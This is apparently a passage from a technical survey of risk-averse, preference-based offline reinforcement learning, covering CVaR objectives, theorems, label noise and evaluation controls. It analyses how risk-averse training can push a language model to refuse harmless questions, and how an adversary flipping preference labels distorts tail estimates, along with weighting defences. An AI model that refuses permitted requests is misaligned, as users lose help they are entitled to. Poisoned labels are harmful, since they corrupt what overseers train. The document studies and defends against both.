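Someone worried mainly about harm could give each response a cost and control the tail of the cost distribution. Controlling CVaR at only one risk level may not be enough. Suppose the reference model's responses have a cost of 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while a trained model's responses have a cost of 5 with probability 0.02, 20 with probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise. The trained model has a lower mean cost (0.3 against 0.5) and a lower average cost over its worst tenth of responses (3 against 5), but 1% of its responses are four times as harmful as the reference model's worst.

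The trained model would fail a stricter condition, first-order stochastic dominance, which requires a model to be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. A model that meets this condition has a tail cost no higher than the reference's at every α. But checking the condition for very rare harms takes a great many samples, and the check still relies on the costs being right.

### Refusal as the safe choice

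A language model can nearly always avoid a bad outcome by declining to answer. Refusals also resemble one another, so a reward model is trained on many similar examples and predicts their reward with little spread. Useful answers to unusual questions vary much more. Risk-averse training can therefore favor refusal even when the question is harmless.

Suppose a helpful answer to an unusual medical question has a mean reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With normal distributions, CVaR at α = 0.1 is about −1.5 for the answer and −0.5 for the refusal, so the model refuses. It answers only if α is above about 0.29. The same thing happened in Atari Breakout, where scoring policies by a low percentile favoured one that never released the ball.

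In this example, RAPO instead makes the helpful answer more likely. The weighted average reward is 0.04, so the score S is positive for the helpful answer and negative for the refusal. Uncertainty reduces how far an answer's probability moves under RAPO, whereas under CVaR it reduces the answer's value. Methods that work like RAPO are therefore less likely to make a model refuse when the reward is uncertain.

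The safety test of UA-PbRL couldn't detect excessive refusal, because all 280 prompts came from categories of harm. Xu and colleagues present the win rates as evidence about the increase in evasive responses, but the judge prioritised safety, so evasive responses would usually win. In their one published example, a user asks how to falsify passports and driver's licences. The model trained with ordinary RLHF lists methods, while the UA-PbRL model declines, suggests asking on Quora or Reddit, and offers to find legal resources.

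Testing for unnecessary refusals would also require harmless prompts, especially ones that resemble dangerous requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The RAPO experiments come closest to such a test, since their prompts were general instructions and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses. A policy that refused most of the prompts would probably have scored below the reference, and few of the RAPO policies did. But Banerjee and colleagues did not count refusals, and no experiment described here measures how many harmless requests a model trained with CVaR would refuse.

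## What has been proved, and what wrong labels do

Experiments compare methods on particular tasks, but a designer can't use them to work out how many preference comparisons a new task will need. A theorem can provide that number if its assumptions hold. The main theorems for offline preference data concern expected return, while those that combine CVaR with preferences concern online learners, which can run a policy and then ask people about the result.

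UA-PbRL has neither kind of guarantee. Xu and colleagues prove that their reward update converges to the most probable returns, given a prior and a set of comparisons. Their theorem doesn't cover how far those returns are from the true ones, whether the learned spread σ measures uncertainty, or how good the final policy is.

### An offline guarantee for expected return

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm called FREEHAND:

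1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function in the chosen class whose total log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best fit's.
3. Score each policy by its lowest expected return, relative to a reference, under any reward function in this set. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Subtracting a reference cancels the constant that comparisons cannot determine, as in BROIL's relative version. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recorded behaviour as the reference.

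In the earlier example, trajectory X won 3 of 3 comparisons and trajectory Y won 60 of 100, all against average opponents. A margin of 3 allows any reward function under which the recorded answers are at most e³ (about 20) times less probable than under the best fit. X's return could then be as low as −0.54 and Y's as low as −0.09, so Y is the better choice, as it was under CVaR at α = 0.1. The average recorded trajectory scores 0 under every reward function, so a learner that is free to imitate the recordings would do that instead of choosing Y. If Y had won 120 of 200 comparisons, its lowest return would be just above 0 and the learner would choose Y.

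The theorem compares the learned policy with any target policy, which may be the best one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected return falls short of the target's by at most

constant × (D / m) × √( log(M/δ) / N )

N is the number of comparisons, and M measures how many distinguishable reward functions the class contains. For a reward that is linear in d features, log M grows roughly in proportion to d. D measures how well the data cover the target policy, and is 0 when the target is the reference. The learned policy is therefore, with high probability, at least as good as the recorded behaviour. These results assume that the class contains the true reward function.

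The remaining factor, m, is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a gap in return into a preference probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 1/m is about 5 if returns differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of 1/m, so by this bound the wider range needs nearly 900 times as many. Large gaps are hard to measure because making them larger barely changes people's choices. Under the model, people prefer the better trajectory 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6. Their choices therefore clearly show that a disaster is worse than an ordinary trip, but give little information about how much worse it is.

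The bound above assumes known dynamics. When the dynamics are unknown, the algorithm also takes the worst case over plausible dynamics, and the bound has a second term for errors in estimating them. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the third step is computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the strict limit on the set with a penalty, which makes the method practical, but it is then no longer the algorithm in the theorem.

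### Why more comparisons can't replace coverage

Each reward function in the class has an error in its estimate of how much better the target policy is than the reference, and a root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs. D is the largest ratio of the first error to the second across the class, so it is small when every reward function that fits the recorded pairs well is also accurate about the target.

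Suppose an episode has two steps, each with a choice between actions a and b, and the data contain only the sequences ab and ba. Either a earns 1 and b earns 0 at each step, or the reverse. Both recorded sequences return 1 in either case, so people choose between them at random, and no number of comparisons would show which case is true. The best sequence is aa in the first case and bb in the second, with a return of 2. Every policy's expected return is therefore at least 1 below the best in at least one case, and D is infinite.

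The data in this example contain both actions at both steps, which would be enough if they also included the reward for each step. Zhan and colleagues prove that such coverage is not enough in general when people compare whole trajectories, even if the true return is a sum of step rewards.

Covering whole trajectories is enough, but it can require a lot of data. Suppose the recorded policy chooses between two actions at random at each of 10 steps, and the target policy always chooses the same one. On average, only 1 recording in 1,024 matches the target. If the reward could be any function of the whole trajectory, D² could be as high as 1,024, and the required number of comparisons grows in proportion to D². If the return is a sum of step rewards, D² is only 5, because comparisons between other trajectories also give information about the target's steps. A correct assumption about the form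 of the reward can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

People could also compare two actions in the same state. Zhan and colleagues show that covering the relevant states and actions is then enough, as long as near-ties between actions are rare. But their model requires people to judge each action by what would follow if every later decision were optimal, which is hard to do.

### Tail-risk guarantees for online learners

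Theorems about online learning usually bound the regret, which is the gap between the best policy's value and the value of the policy used, summed over K episodes. If regret grows like √K, the average gap per episode shrinks toward zero.

*Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses the stepwise tail measure, which takes the worst α fraction of next states at every step. The learner records one reference trajectory at the start. In each later episode, it picks the plausible reward function and dynamics that allow the highest value, runs the best policy under them, and asks a person to compare the result with the reference. Over K episodes of H steps, the regret bound grows like √(K / α^(H+1)), with other factors that depend on H and the complexity of the model.

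At α = 0.1 and H = 10, the α term multiplies the bound by about 316,000. Chen and colleagues prove that exponential growth with H is unavoidable in general, even when the reward is known. The stepwise measure counts only episodes in which every transition falls in its worst tenth of outcomes. With nine transitions, that is one episode in a billion, yet the learner has to estimate what happens in those episodes.

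*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) covers both stepwise and static CVaR, along with other weighted averages of quantiles. Comparisons reveal only differences between trajectories' total rewards, and many different step rewards add up to the same totals. The paper proves that this ambiguity is harmless for either measure in finite problems. Rewards already earned are constants, and adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to CVaR.

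In each episode, RA-PbRL keeps the policies that could still be best, runs the two whose values might differ most, and asks which trajectory is better. Its regret for static CVaR grows like √K / α. The stepwise bound is also divided by the square root of the probability of the rarest reachable state. With a state that comes up once in a billion episodes, the combined factor at α = 0.1 is again about 316,000. (The printed stepwise bound has a reward term that doesn't grow with K. The static bound's reward term does, so a factor of √K is probably missing.)

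Ni and Lai also bound the regret for static CVaR. The table shows how much the α term multiplies each bound when α falls from 1 to 0.1, for 10-step episodes in which every label is an honest answer.

| Result | Tail measure | Multiplier at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | stepwise | about 316,000 |
| Zhao and colleagues | stepwise | 10, with a separate factor for rare states |
| Zhao and colleagues | static | 10 |
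| Ni and Lai, known dynamics | static | 3.2 |
| Ni and Lai, unknown dynamics | static | up to 10 |

These are upper bounds from different proofs, so the table does not rank the algorithms.

Zhao and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues' arbitrary reference makes regret grow in proportion to K. That is true if the learner must rerun a poor reference policy in every episode, because RA-PbRL's definition of regret counts both policies. But Chen and colleagues' algorithm records the reference once and reuses it.

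In a test problem with four states, three actions and six steps, RA-PbRL had lower regret than Chen and colleagues' algorithm and an older risk-neutral one. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of RA-PbRL on HalfCheetah with 10 million steps and 10,000 simulated preferences, but it used linear approximations and gradient descent, which the theorems don't cover.

### Why optimism fails on fixed data

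All three online algorithms are optimistic about uncertain values. Suppose the comparisons place a familiar route's value between 4.9 and 5.1, and a rarely judged route's between 0 and 9. An optimistic learner takes the second route because it might be worth 9. A pessimistic learner would stay on the familiar route and never get data on the other. If the second route is worth 0, an optimistic online learner soon goes back to the familiar one, but an optimistic offline learner gets no new data to correct its choice and loses about 5 on every trip.

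An optimistic learner's loss is provably at most the width of the uncertainty about the policy it chose. Online, that uncertainty shrinks because running the policy produces new comparisons. For a pessimistic learner, the bound is instead the width of the uncertainty about the target policy, which is already small if the recorded data cover the target.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses both rules in a setting where the recordings are fixed but people can still answer new questions. The learner is optimistic when it chooses which simulated trajectories to ask about and pessimistic when it chooses the final policy. For a simpler version that asks only about recorded trajectories, the paper bounds the loss by two terms. One shrinks as the number of recorded steps grows and the other as the number of labels grows, so more labels cannot make up for poor knowledge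 of the dynamics.

The online results also concern a different risk from the one that motivates UA-PbRL. These algorithms guard against bad luck in the environment but seek out behaviour whose reward is uncertain, while UA-PbRL is meant to avoid such behaviour.

### The missing offline guarantee for CVaR

A limited search of papers since June 2025 for an offline CVaR guarantee under preference feedback returned only Ni and Lai's result, which is online. But FREEHAND's proof seems to extend to CVaR over episodes when the dynamics are known. For each plausible reward function, the learner would subtract the reference's expected return from the policy's CVaR, then score the policy by the lowest of these differences.

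If the set contains the true reward function, the learned policy's true score is at least its worst-case score, which is at least the target's worst-case score. It remains to bound the gap between the target's true and worst-case scores. By the reweighting formula for CVaR, this gap is at most a weighted average of reward errors, with weights that average 1 and never exceed 1/α. The average of the squared weights is then at most 1/α, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the gap to √(1/α) times the root-mean-square error on the target's trajectories. If no trajectory is more than T times as common under the target policy as in the data, the shortfall in CVaR is at most

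constant × (1/m) × √( T · log(M/δ) / (αN) )

At α = 0.1, reaching the same precision would therefore take ten times as many comparisons as at α = 1. This sketch is not a published theorem, and its planning step would be at least as hard to compute as FREEHAND's. The sketch also doesn't apply to UA-PbRL, which doesn't take the worst case over a set.

Unknown dynamics would make the bound worse. Ni and Lai give the example of a return that is 0 with probability p, where p is at most α, and 1 otherwise. Its CVaR is 1 − p/α. At α = 0.1, underestimating p by 0.01 raises the estimated mean by 0.01 but the estimated CVaR by 0.1.

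### How wrong labels distort the tail

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for people who sometimes choose the worse trajectory, most often when the two are close, but careless clicks and recording errors are just as likely when the gap is huge. If 10% of all answers are reversed at random, a disastrous trajectory that should beat an average one 1% of the time wins 10.8% of the time, and its estimated return rises from −4.6 to −2.1. The estimate for a mildly bad trajectory that should win 30% of the time rises only from −0.85 to −0.66. However bad a trajectory is, its estimated return cannot fall below about −2.2, because it still wins at least a tenth of its comparisons.

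Random errors like these preserve the order of trajectories but obscure how bad the worst ones are, which a tail objective depends on. A designer who knows the error rate can build it into the preference model. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability, the corrected probability is 0.1 + 0.8P. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee holds for any known increasing curve, and this one has 80% of the original slope, so the bound requires about 1.6 times as many comparisons.

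Targeted errors can do more damage. Suppose a route returns 0 on 5% of trips and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 9.5, and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 5, because half of the worst tenth of trips return 0 and the other half return 10. If an adversary reverses enough labels to raise the estimate for the bad trips from 0 to 2, the estimated mean rises by 0.1 to 9.6, but the estimated CVaR rises by 1 to 6. A risk-averse learner comparing this route with a certain return of 5.5 would then wrongly choose the route. If the same total error were spread evenly over all trips, both measures would rise by only 0.1.

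### Limiting the influence of each label

A reversed label matters most when there are few other labels. With a flat prior, reversing one of X's three wins lowers its most probable return from 1.39 to 0.41, while reversing one of Y's sixty wins lowers Y's most probable return by only 0.04.

Ni and Lai use this fact to defend an online learner. In each episode, a person compares the new trajectory with a fixed reference. An adversary sees the honest answer and may reverse it, up to C times in K episodes. The learner has an upper limit on C but no record of which answers were reversed. Ni and Lai assume that the reward is linear in d known features.

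Before each answer arrives, the learner calculates an uncertainty score u for the comparison. The score is high if earlier comparisons carry little information about the same combination of features. The comparison's weight is 1 if u is at most a threshold χ, and χ/u otherwise. With χ = 0.1, a comparison with u = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2. Each reversed label can then contribute at most χ to the error in the fit, measured on the same scale as u, so with χ = 0.1, 20 reversed labels contribute at most 2. The adversary can't raise a comparison's weight by answering it falsely, because the learner sets the weight first.

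The learner widens its set of plausible reward functions by χC to allow for the attack. It then plans for static CVaR with a running threshold, using the most favourable reward function in the set. Lowering χ limits the attack but also discards honest information about unfamiliar behaviour, so the best χ is inversely proportional to C. With known dynamics and this choice of χ, the regret grows at most like

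(d/m) · √(K/α) + dC / (mα)

apart from logarithms and smaller terms. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy answers. It contains √(1/α) for the same reason as the offline sketch above: the tail weights average 1, so they can't all be large. The second term contains the full 1/α because all the damage from reversed labels may fall on trajectories in the tail, where each counts 1/α times as much as usual.

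The average loss per episode still goes to zero as K grows if C stays fixed, but it may not if the adversary reverses a constant share of the labels. For example, with d = 2, α = 0.1 and 5% of labels reversed, the second term is at least 4 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms, because m is at most 0.25 under the Bradley-Terry model. When returns lie within 1 of the reference, the largest possible loss is 2, so the bound is useless in this case.

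Ni and Lai tested the method on a small simulated problem in which the learner chose one of nine controllers and chance then determined which of four outcomes followed. They set α = 0.2 and ran 6,000 episodes with up to 20 reversed labels. The unweighted method also allowed for corruption but gave every comparison a weight of 1. The table gives the range of mean final regret across four kinds of attack, with ten trials of each.

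| Dynamics | Weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
| Unknown | 3,558 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

With known dynamics, the weighted method had lower regret in every trial, and both methods always kept the true reward function in their plausible sets. A third method, which ignored corruption, could have lower regret than either because its smaller set led to less exploration. But that set became unreliable as the attack grew. With known dynamics, it contained the true reward function from start to finish in only 80% of trials at C = 60 and in none at C = 80. At this scale, protection can add more regret than the attack does, though a learner without protection has no valid guarantee.

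The same weights should work on a fixed dataset if the labels played no part in choosing which trajectories to compare. The learner could process the comparisons in order, build the same plausible set and then choose a policy pessimistically. Aversion to reward uncertainty cannot replace this protection, because the width of a belief depends on the number of labels, not on whether they are right. Suppose a trajectory should have won 30 of 100 comparisons against average opponents, but an adversary turned 30 of its losses into wins. It now has 60 wins, the same record as Y, so a policy trained on CVaR over reward functions would treat it as well supported. Yet its true log-odds are −0.85, about six standard deviations below the estimate.

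## Setting the risk level and testing the policy

Someone who has to approve a trained policy has the recordings, the comparisons and the learned reward model, but usually not the true reward. Neither the theorems nor the benchmark scores give this person a risk level for a new task. A workable procedure is:

1. Rank the recorded trajectories by learned reward and count the comparisons behind the top few per cent. If these have fewer comparisons than the rest, their high rewards may be luck.
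2. Check on held-out comparisons whether the reward model's stated uncertainty matches its errors.
3. Train policies at several risk levels, including α = 1, and train some control policies on deliberately wrong rewards.
4. For each policy, compare the mean return, the tail return and the share of actions that the recordings hardly contain.
5. Choose among the policies by the cost of a bad outcome, then test the chosen one on new episodes.

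The fourth step needs a measure of how well the data support an action. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, train a network that gives each state and action a score between 0 and 1, which is high where the recordings are dense. Because typical scores vary between datasets, they set the cut-off at the dataset's own mean score minus a chosen number of standard deviations. They use this cut-off to decide which actions to ask about, but it would work equally well for counting a policy's unsupported actions.

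### Checking the spread on held-out comparisons

Suppose the reward model predicts that one segment's return exceeds another's by 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on that gap. Averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over this distribution gives an 88% chance that a person prefers the first segment. With a standard deviation of 2, the chance would be 78%. So if people choose the predicted winner in only 78% of pairs with a predicted gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the reward model is overconfident. With 100 such pairs, the standard error of the observed share is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect this 10-point difference.

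The predicted gap could also be wrong, because a true gap of 1.25 with no uncertainty gives 78% too. Pairs with different stated deviations help distinguish the two explanations. The designer can multiply all the gaps by one factor and all the deviations by another, choosing the factors that make the held-out answers most probable. If the best factor for the deviations is 3, a CVaR at α = 0.1 should deduct about 5.3 of the stated standard deviations instead of 1.75.

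The held-out pairs should contain only trajectories that the reward model never saw in training, or the check will partly measure memorization. The check should also test rarely compared behaviour separately, because a reward model can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident about this behaviour, where the risk-averse policy relies on it most. But this group also has the fewest comparisons to hold out.

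### Ten episodes in the tail

If the designer can run the policy for 100 test episodes, the estimate of CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average of the ten lowest returns. For normally distributed returns with standard deviation σ, the standard error is 0.10σ for the mean and 0.19σ for CVaR. Reducing the standard error for CVaR to 0.10σ takes about 370 episodes.

Rare disasters are much harder to measure. Suppose 1% of episodes end in an accident that costs 1,000 points. Accidents then lower the true CVaR at α = 0.1 by about 100. In a test of 100 episodes, the estimated effect is 0 if there are no accidents (a 37% chance), 100 if there is one (37%), and at least 200 if there are two or more (26%). Even after 100 episodes without an accident, an accident rate of 3% is still just plausible at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 episodes without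 an accident.

Picking the risk level with the highest estimated tail return biases that estimate upward. If four policies are equally good, the highest of their four estimates is too high by about one standard error on average. The last step of the procedure therefore uses new episodes.

The choice between policies can depend on how harmful an accident is. Suppose a risk-neutral policy has an average return of 100 per episode and accidents in 2% of episodes, while a policy trained at α = 0.1 has an average return of 94 and accidents in 0.5%. If these returns exclude the harm from accidents, the cautious policy is better whenever an accident is worse than losing 6 / 0.015 = 400 units of return. Each policy must run for about 440 episodes before the difference in accident rates reaches two standard errors.

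Choosing a policy by its measured results is safer than fixing α in advance, because a lower α did not reliably improve the worst outcomes in Risky Ant. Training with different values of α then serves only to produce candidates. If nobody can quantify how bad the bad outcome is, the reweighting formula offers another way to choose α. A policy that wins at α = 0.2 still wins if its bad outcomes are up to five times as likely as estimated. So if surprising losses are three times as common in the held-out check as predicted, α should be at most a third.

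### Estimating the tail without running the policy

Where even a trial run is too dangerous, the designer has to estimate the policy's returns from the recordings, which is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method gives every recorded trajectory a weight:

w = the product over all steps of π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the policy that produced the recordings. Trajectories that π would produce more often than π_b get a larger weight. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. To estimate CVaR, we sort the trajectories by return, add up their normalised weights from the lowest return until the sum reaches α, and take the weighted average of those returns.

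The weights become very unequal in long episodes, which makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight is 1.04 for one step and 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, for 100 steps. A thousand recorded episodes then give about as much information as 20 episodes of the new policy, so the worst tenth amounts to about two episodes. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average squared weight over 100 steps is about 2.8 million, and the estimate is useless.

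A learned critic avoids these weights but can be badly biased, as CODAC's was on Walker2d. A simulator learned from the recordings can run any number of episodes, but it has little basis for predicting hazards that don't appear in the recordings.

All these methods also need a reward. If the evaluator uses the reward model that trained the policy, errors the policy exploited in training also inflate its score. One remedy is to split the comparisons in half, fit a reward model to each half, train the policy with one model and score it with the other. Chance errors in the second model didn't affect the choice of policy, so they don't favour it. However, each model has only half the data, and errors common to both halves remain.

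### Good scores from wrong rewards

Even with a simulator and the true reward, a high score may be weak evidence that the learned reward is good. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with a constant and trained policies as usual. The table gives the policies' true returns, averaged over three seeds.

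| Dataset | True reward | Dataset's average reward at every step | Zero at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Maze2D medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

Training with a constant reward barely reduced performance on the first three datasets, although a constant reward contains no information about the task. When the reward is zero, the algorithm used here simply imitates the recorded behaviour, which is enough if that behaviour is good. The third row is weaker evidence, because the policy trained on expert data did far worse than the one trained on medium data whatever the reward, so the algorithm probably failed there. In Maze2D, the recordings show a ball travelling to random places, so imitating them doesn't bring it to the goal. Shin and colleagues' measure of degradation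 was 20% or more on only five of the 17 datasets, and they recommend those five for testing learned rewards.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. They used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets, the resulting policies did better than both the recorded behaviour and imitation, and occasionally better than policies trained on the true reward.

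Li and colleagues argue that pessimism gives a policy an incentive to stay where it has data for the rest of the episode. In Hopper, a recording stops when the robot falls, so the longest recordings show the best hopping. To stay within the data, a policy must keep hopping, whatever reward it receives. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the given reward among policies that stay within the data, so the reward matters little if all of those policies are good.

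The effect depends on how people collected the data. All the HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information, and in most cases training with wrong rewards did, at best, about as well as imitation. In the medium-replay sets for Hopper and Walker2d, a policy can stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor, and training with the true reward generally worked best.

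This matters for UA-PbRL because its largest gain in mean return came on Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode. Part of that gain could come from staying within the data. However, conservative Q-learning, whose penalty UA-PbRL's critic borrows, did badly with wrong rewards on most Walker2d datasets, which is evidence against this explanation. Running UA-PbRL itself with wrong rewards would show whether it holds, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing so.

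Yang and colleagues did include these controls for OPRIDE, which learns from only ten comparisons. They used Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks. The table shows their controls alongside OPRIDE and two rival methods of choosing which comparisons to request, OPRL (Shin and colleagues) and IDRL.

| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward | OPRL | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
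| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

In the push task, OPRIDE scored 59.1 with ten comparisons, 1.6 points more than training with no reward, and the rival methods scored less than training with no reward. Without such a control, OPRIDE's score would have looked like a success for preference learning. In soccer, training with the reversed reward came within 1.4 points of the best of these three methods. The sweep task was the only one in which a learned reward clearly made most of the difference.

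A risk-averse method needs the same controls, with tail return and violations reported as well as the mean. Another control suited to preference data is to shuffle the answers while keeping the pairs. Every trajectory then appears in as many comparisons as before, but the answers no longer reflect people's preferences. If a policy trained on the shuffled data still avoids the risky region, its caution comes from the recordings or the comparison counts.

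Li and colleagues also propose a score for how much a dataset helps a policy trained with a wrong reward. The score is the best achievable return divided by the gap between that return and the worst control's return. If the best return is 100 and the worst control reaches 80, the score is 100/20 = 5. If the worst control reaches only 20, the score is 100/80 = 1.25. A dataset with a high score is a poor test of rewards.

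A designer can use the same effect. Li and colleagues removed every step with a safety cost from a benchmark's recordings and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These performed comparably to the best specialised safety method for each task, except in a group of tasks where the robot moves in circles. If someone can recognise dangerous steps in the recordings, deleting them may be simpler than training a risk-averse policy, but the policy can stay within the remaining data only if those data cover some safe course of action from start to finish.

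### Failures and how to recognise them

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward spread collapses to zero | spread keeps falling with more training while held-out error doesn't | fit the spread with a likelihood, and use targets that really vary |
| Spread measures novelty instead of harm | rare behaviour scores low even when people preferred it | get comparisons of rare behaviour, or lower the weight on reward uncertainty |
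| Caution counted twice | weakening either safeguard improves both mean and tail | tune the two safeguards separately |
| Policy only copies the data | same return as imitation and as the zero-reward control | weaken the critic's penalty, or use imitation, which is simpler |
| Confident errors | other people's answers contradict predictions with a small spread | have a second group relabel a sample, including high-scoring behaviour |

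UA-PbRL's squared-error loss makes the reward spread prone to collapse. If it does, the policy becomes risk-neutral about the reward, which is easy to miss because training still looks normal. Policies trained at α = 1 and α = 0.1 then differ only in how they treat the environment's randomness.

Confusing novelty with harm is harder to avoid. Zhou and colleagues treat one minus their support score as epistemic uncertainty, but the score depends only on how common an action is, so an excellent rare manoeuvre and a disastrous one can get the same value. They use the score to make the critic's penalty weak for familiar actions and strong for unfamiliar ones. This is sensible for value estimates that need data, but an approver shouldn't read the score as a probability of harm.

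Double caution arises because rare behaviour tends to have both an uncertain reward and few recordings. Suppose a rare action has a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a familiar one has a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. CVaR at α = 0.1 gives 3.6 and 2.8, so the rare action scores higher. The critic's penalty might lower the rare action by 1.5 and raise the familiar one by 0.375, as in the earlier CODAC example. Applied to the means, it gives 3.5 and 3.4, so the rare action still scores higher. With both safeguards, the scores are 2.1 and 3.2, so the policy takes the familiar action, even though it would take the rare one under either safeguard alone.

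The algorithm in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, called Sim-OPRL, has separate weights for the two kinds of doubt. It trains the policy on

estimated reward − λ_R · (disagreement about the reward) − λ_T · (disagreement about the next state)

A designer can therefore reduce λ_R and see how the tail changes while keeping λ_T fixed. In a small test problem, removing pessimism from the final policy lowered its return, so the aim is to divide the caution sensibly rather than remove it.

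No choice of α will reveal a confident error. In the previous section, an adversary raised a trajectory's record from 30 wins to 60. That trajectory would pass every check that uses the same labels, and it would also pass the held-out comparisons if the adversary had altered their labels too.

### Buying labels instead of avoiding doubt

If people can still answer questions, removing uncertainty about the reward is often better than avoiding it. Suppose the crossing that people had hardly judged is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and a familiar route is worth 6. A risk-averse policy takes the familiar route and earns 6. A risk-neutral policy takes the crossing and earns 7 on average, but with a one in ten chance that every trip is a disaster. If someone first compares the two routes once, then under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer the crossing 98% of the time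 if it is good and almost never if it is bad. A policy that follows their answer earns about 9.5 on average and almost never takes a bad crossing. Labels would not help with route A, where the crashes come from chance in the environment, so risk aversion is still useful there.

The gain depends on choosing useful comparisons. OPRL requests comparisons between the recorded segments on which its reward models' predictions differ most. Sim-OPRL instead simulates policies that might be best under some plausible reward and requests comparisons between the simulated behaviours, which avoids asking about behaviour that no good policy would show. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale.

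| Task | OPRL, by disagreement | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Small star-shaped problem | 30 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 71 | 50 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 |

The saving is about a quarter in Gridworld and two thirds in the sepsis task, and it depends on a good model of the environment. According to the paper's theory, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the acceptable loss and ε_T is the loss from errors in the environment model alone. If ε is 20 and the model's errors cause a loss of 10, the designer needs four times as many comparisons as with a perfect model. If they cause a loss of 15, the designer needs sixteen times as many. Beyond 20, the theory does not guarantee that any number of comparisons is enough.

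OPRIDE trains a value function for each of several reward models, then selects for comparison the pair of recorded trajectories whose difference in value the functions disagree about most. With ten comparisons per task, its scores on ten Meta-World tasks average 67.3 (the paper reports 65.3), against 57.0 for IDRL and 30.4 for OPRL. The choice of pairs matters a great deal in some tasks. On peg insertion, OPRIDE scored 79.0, but the same method scored 13.8 with random pairs and 9.7 with pairs chosen by disagreement between reward models.

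OPRIDE also adds caution by lowering the discount factor where value estimates vary most. The best results came from factors between about 0.7 and 0.8. Lowering the factor is pessimistic only if rewards are positive. If the factor is 0.7 at every step, a crash penalty of 20 that comes ten steps later counts as only 0.6, compared with 18 at a factor of 0.99. A designer worried about late disasters should use OPRIDE's questions without lowering the discount factor.

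*UBP2* is suitable only when the learner may act in the real environment, since it deliberately explores where reward, dynamics or value are uncertain. On ten Meta-World tasks, its success rate averaged 76.1% over the course of training, against 60.8% to 62.6% for three alternatives. This average reflects how fast the method learns from a fixed budget of simulated labels, so it can't be converted directly into a number of labels saved. The average fell only to 75.5% without the bonus for reward uncertainty, but to 69.3% without the method of choosing questions.

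Having the reward model label new pairs itself reduces the number of human comparisons needed. *LEASE* starts from 100 human comparisons instead of the 2,000 its baseline used, and reports similar performance. It keeps a generated label only if its three reward models are confident and nearly agree. This filter is meant to reduce the share of wrong generated labels, because the paper's error bound grows with that share. However, stricter thresholds leave fewer and less varied pairs.

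However, the generated labels contain no new human judgement. If all three reward models share a mistake, the filter keeps the wrong labels and training reinforces them. The danger is greater for a method like UA-PbRL, whose uncertainty depends on the number of votes. A trajectory with three real wins and 97 generated ones would look as well supported as one that people had judged a hundred times. A designer who uses generated labels to improve the mean reward should leave them out of the vote counts that determine the spread.
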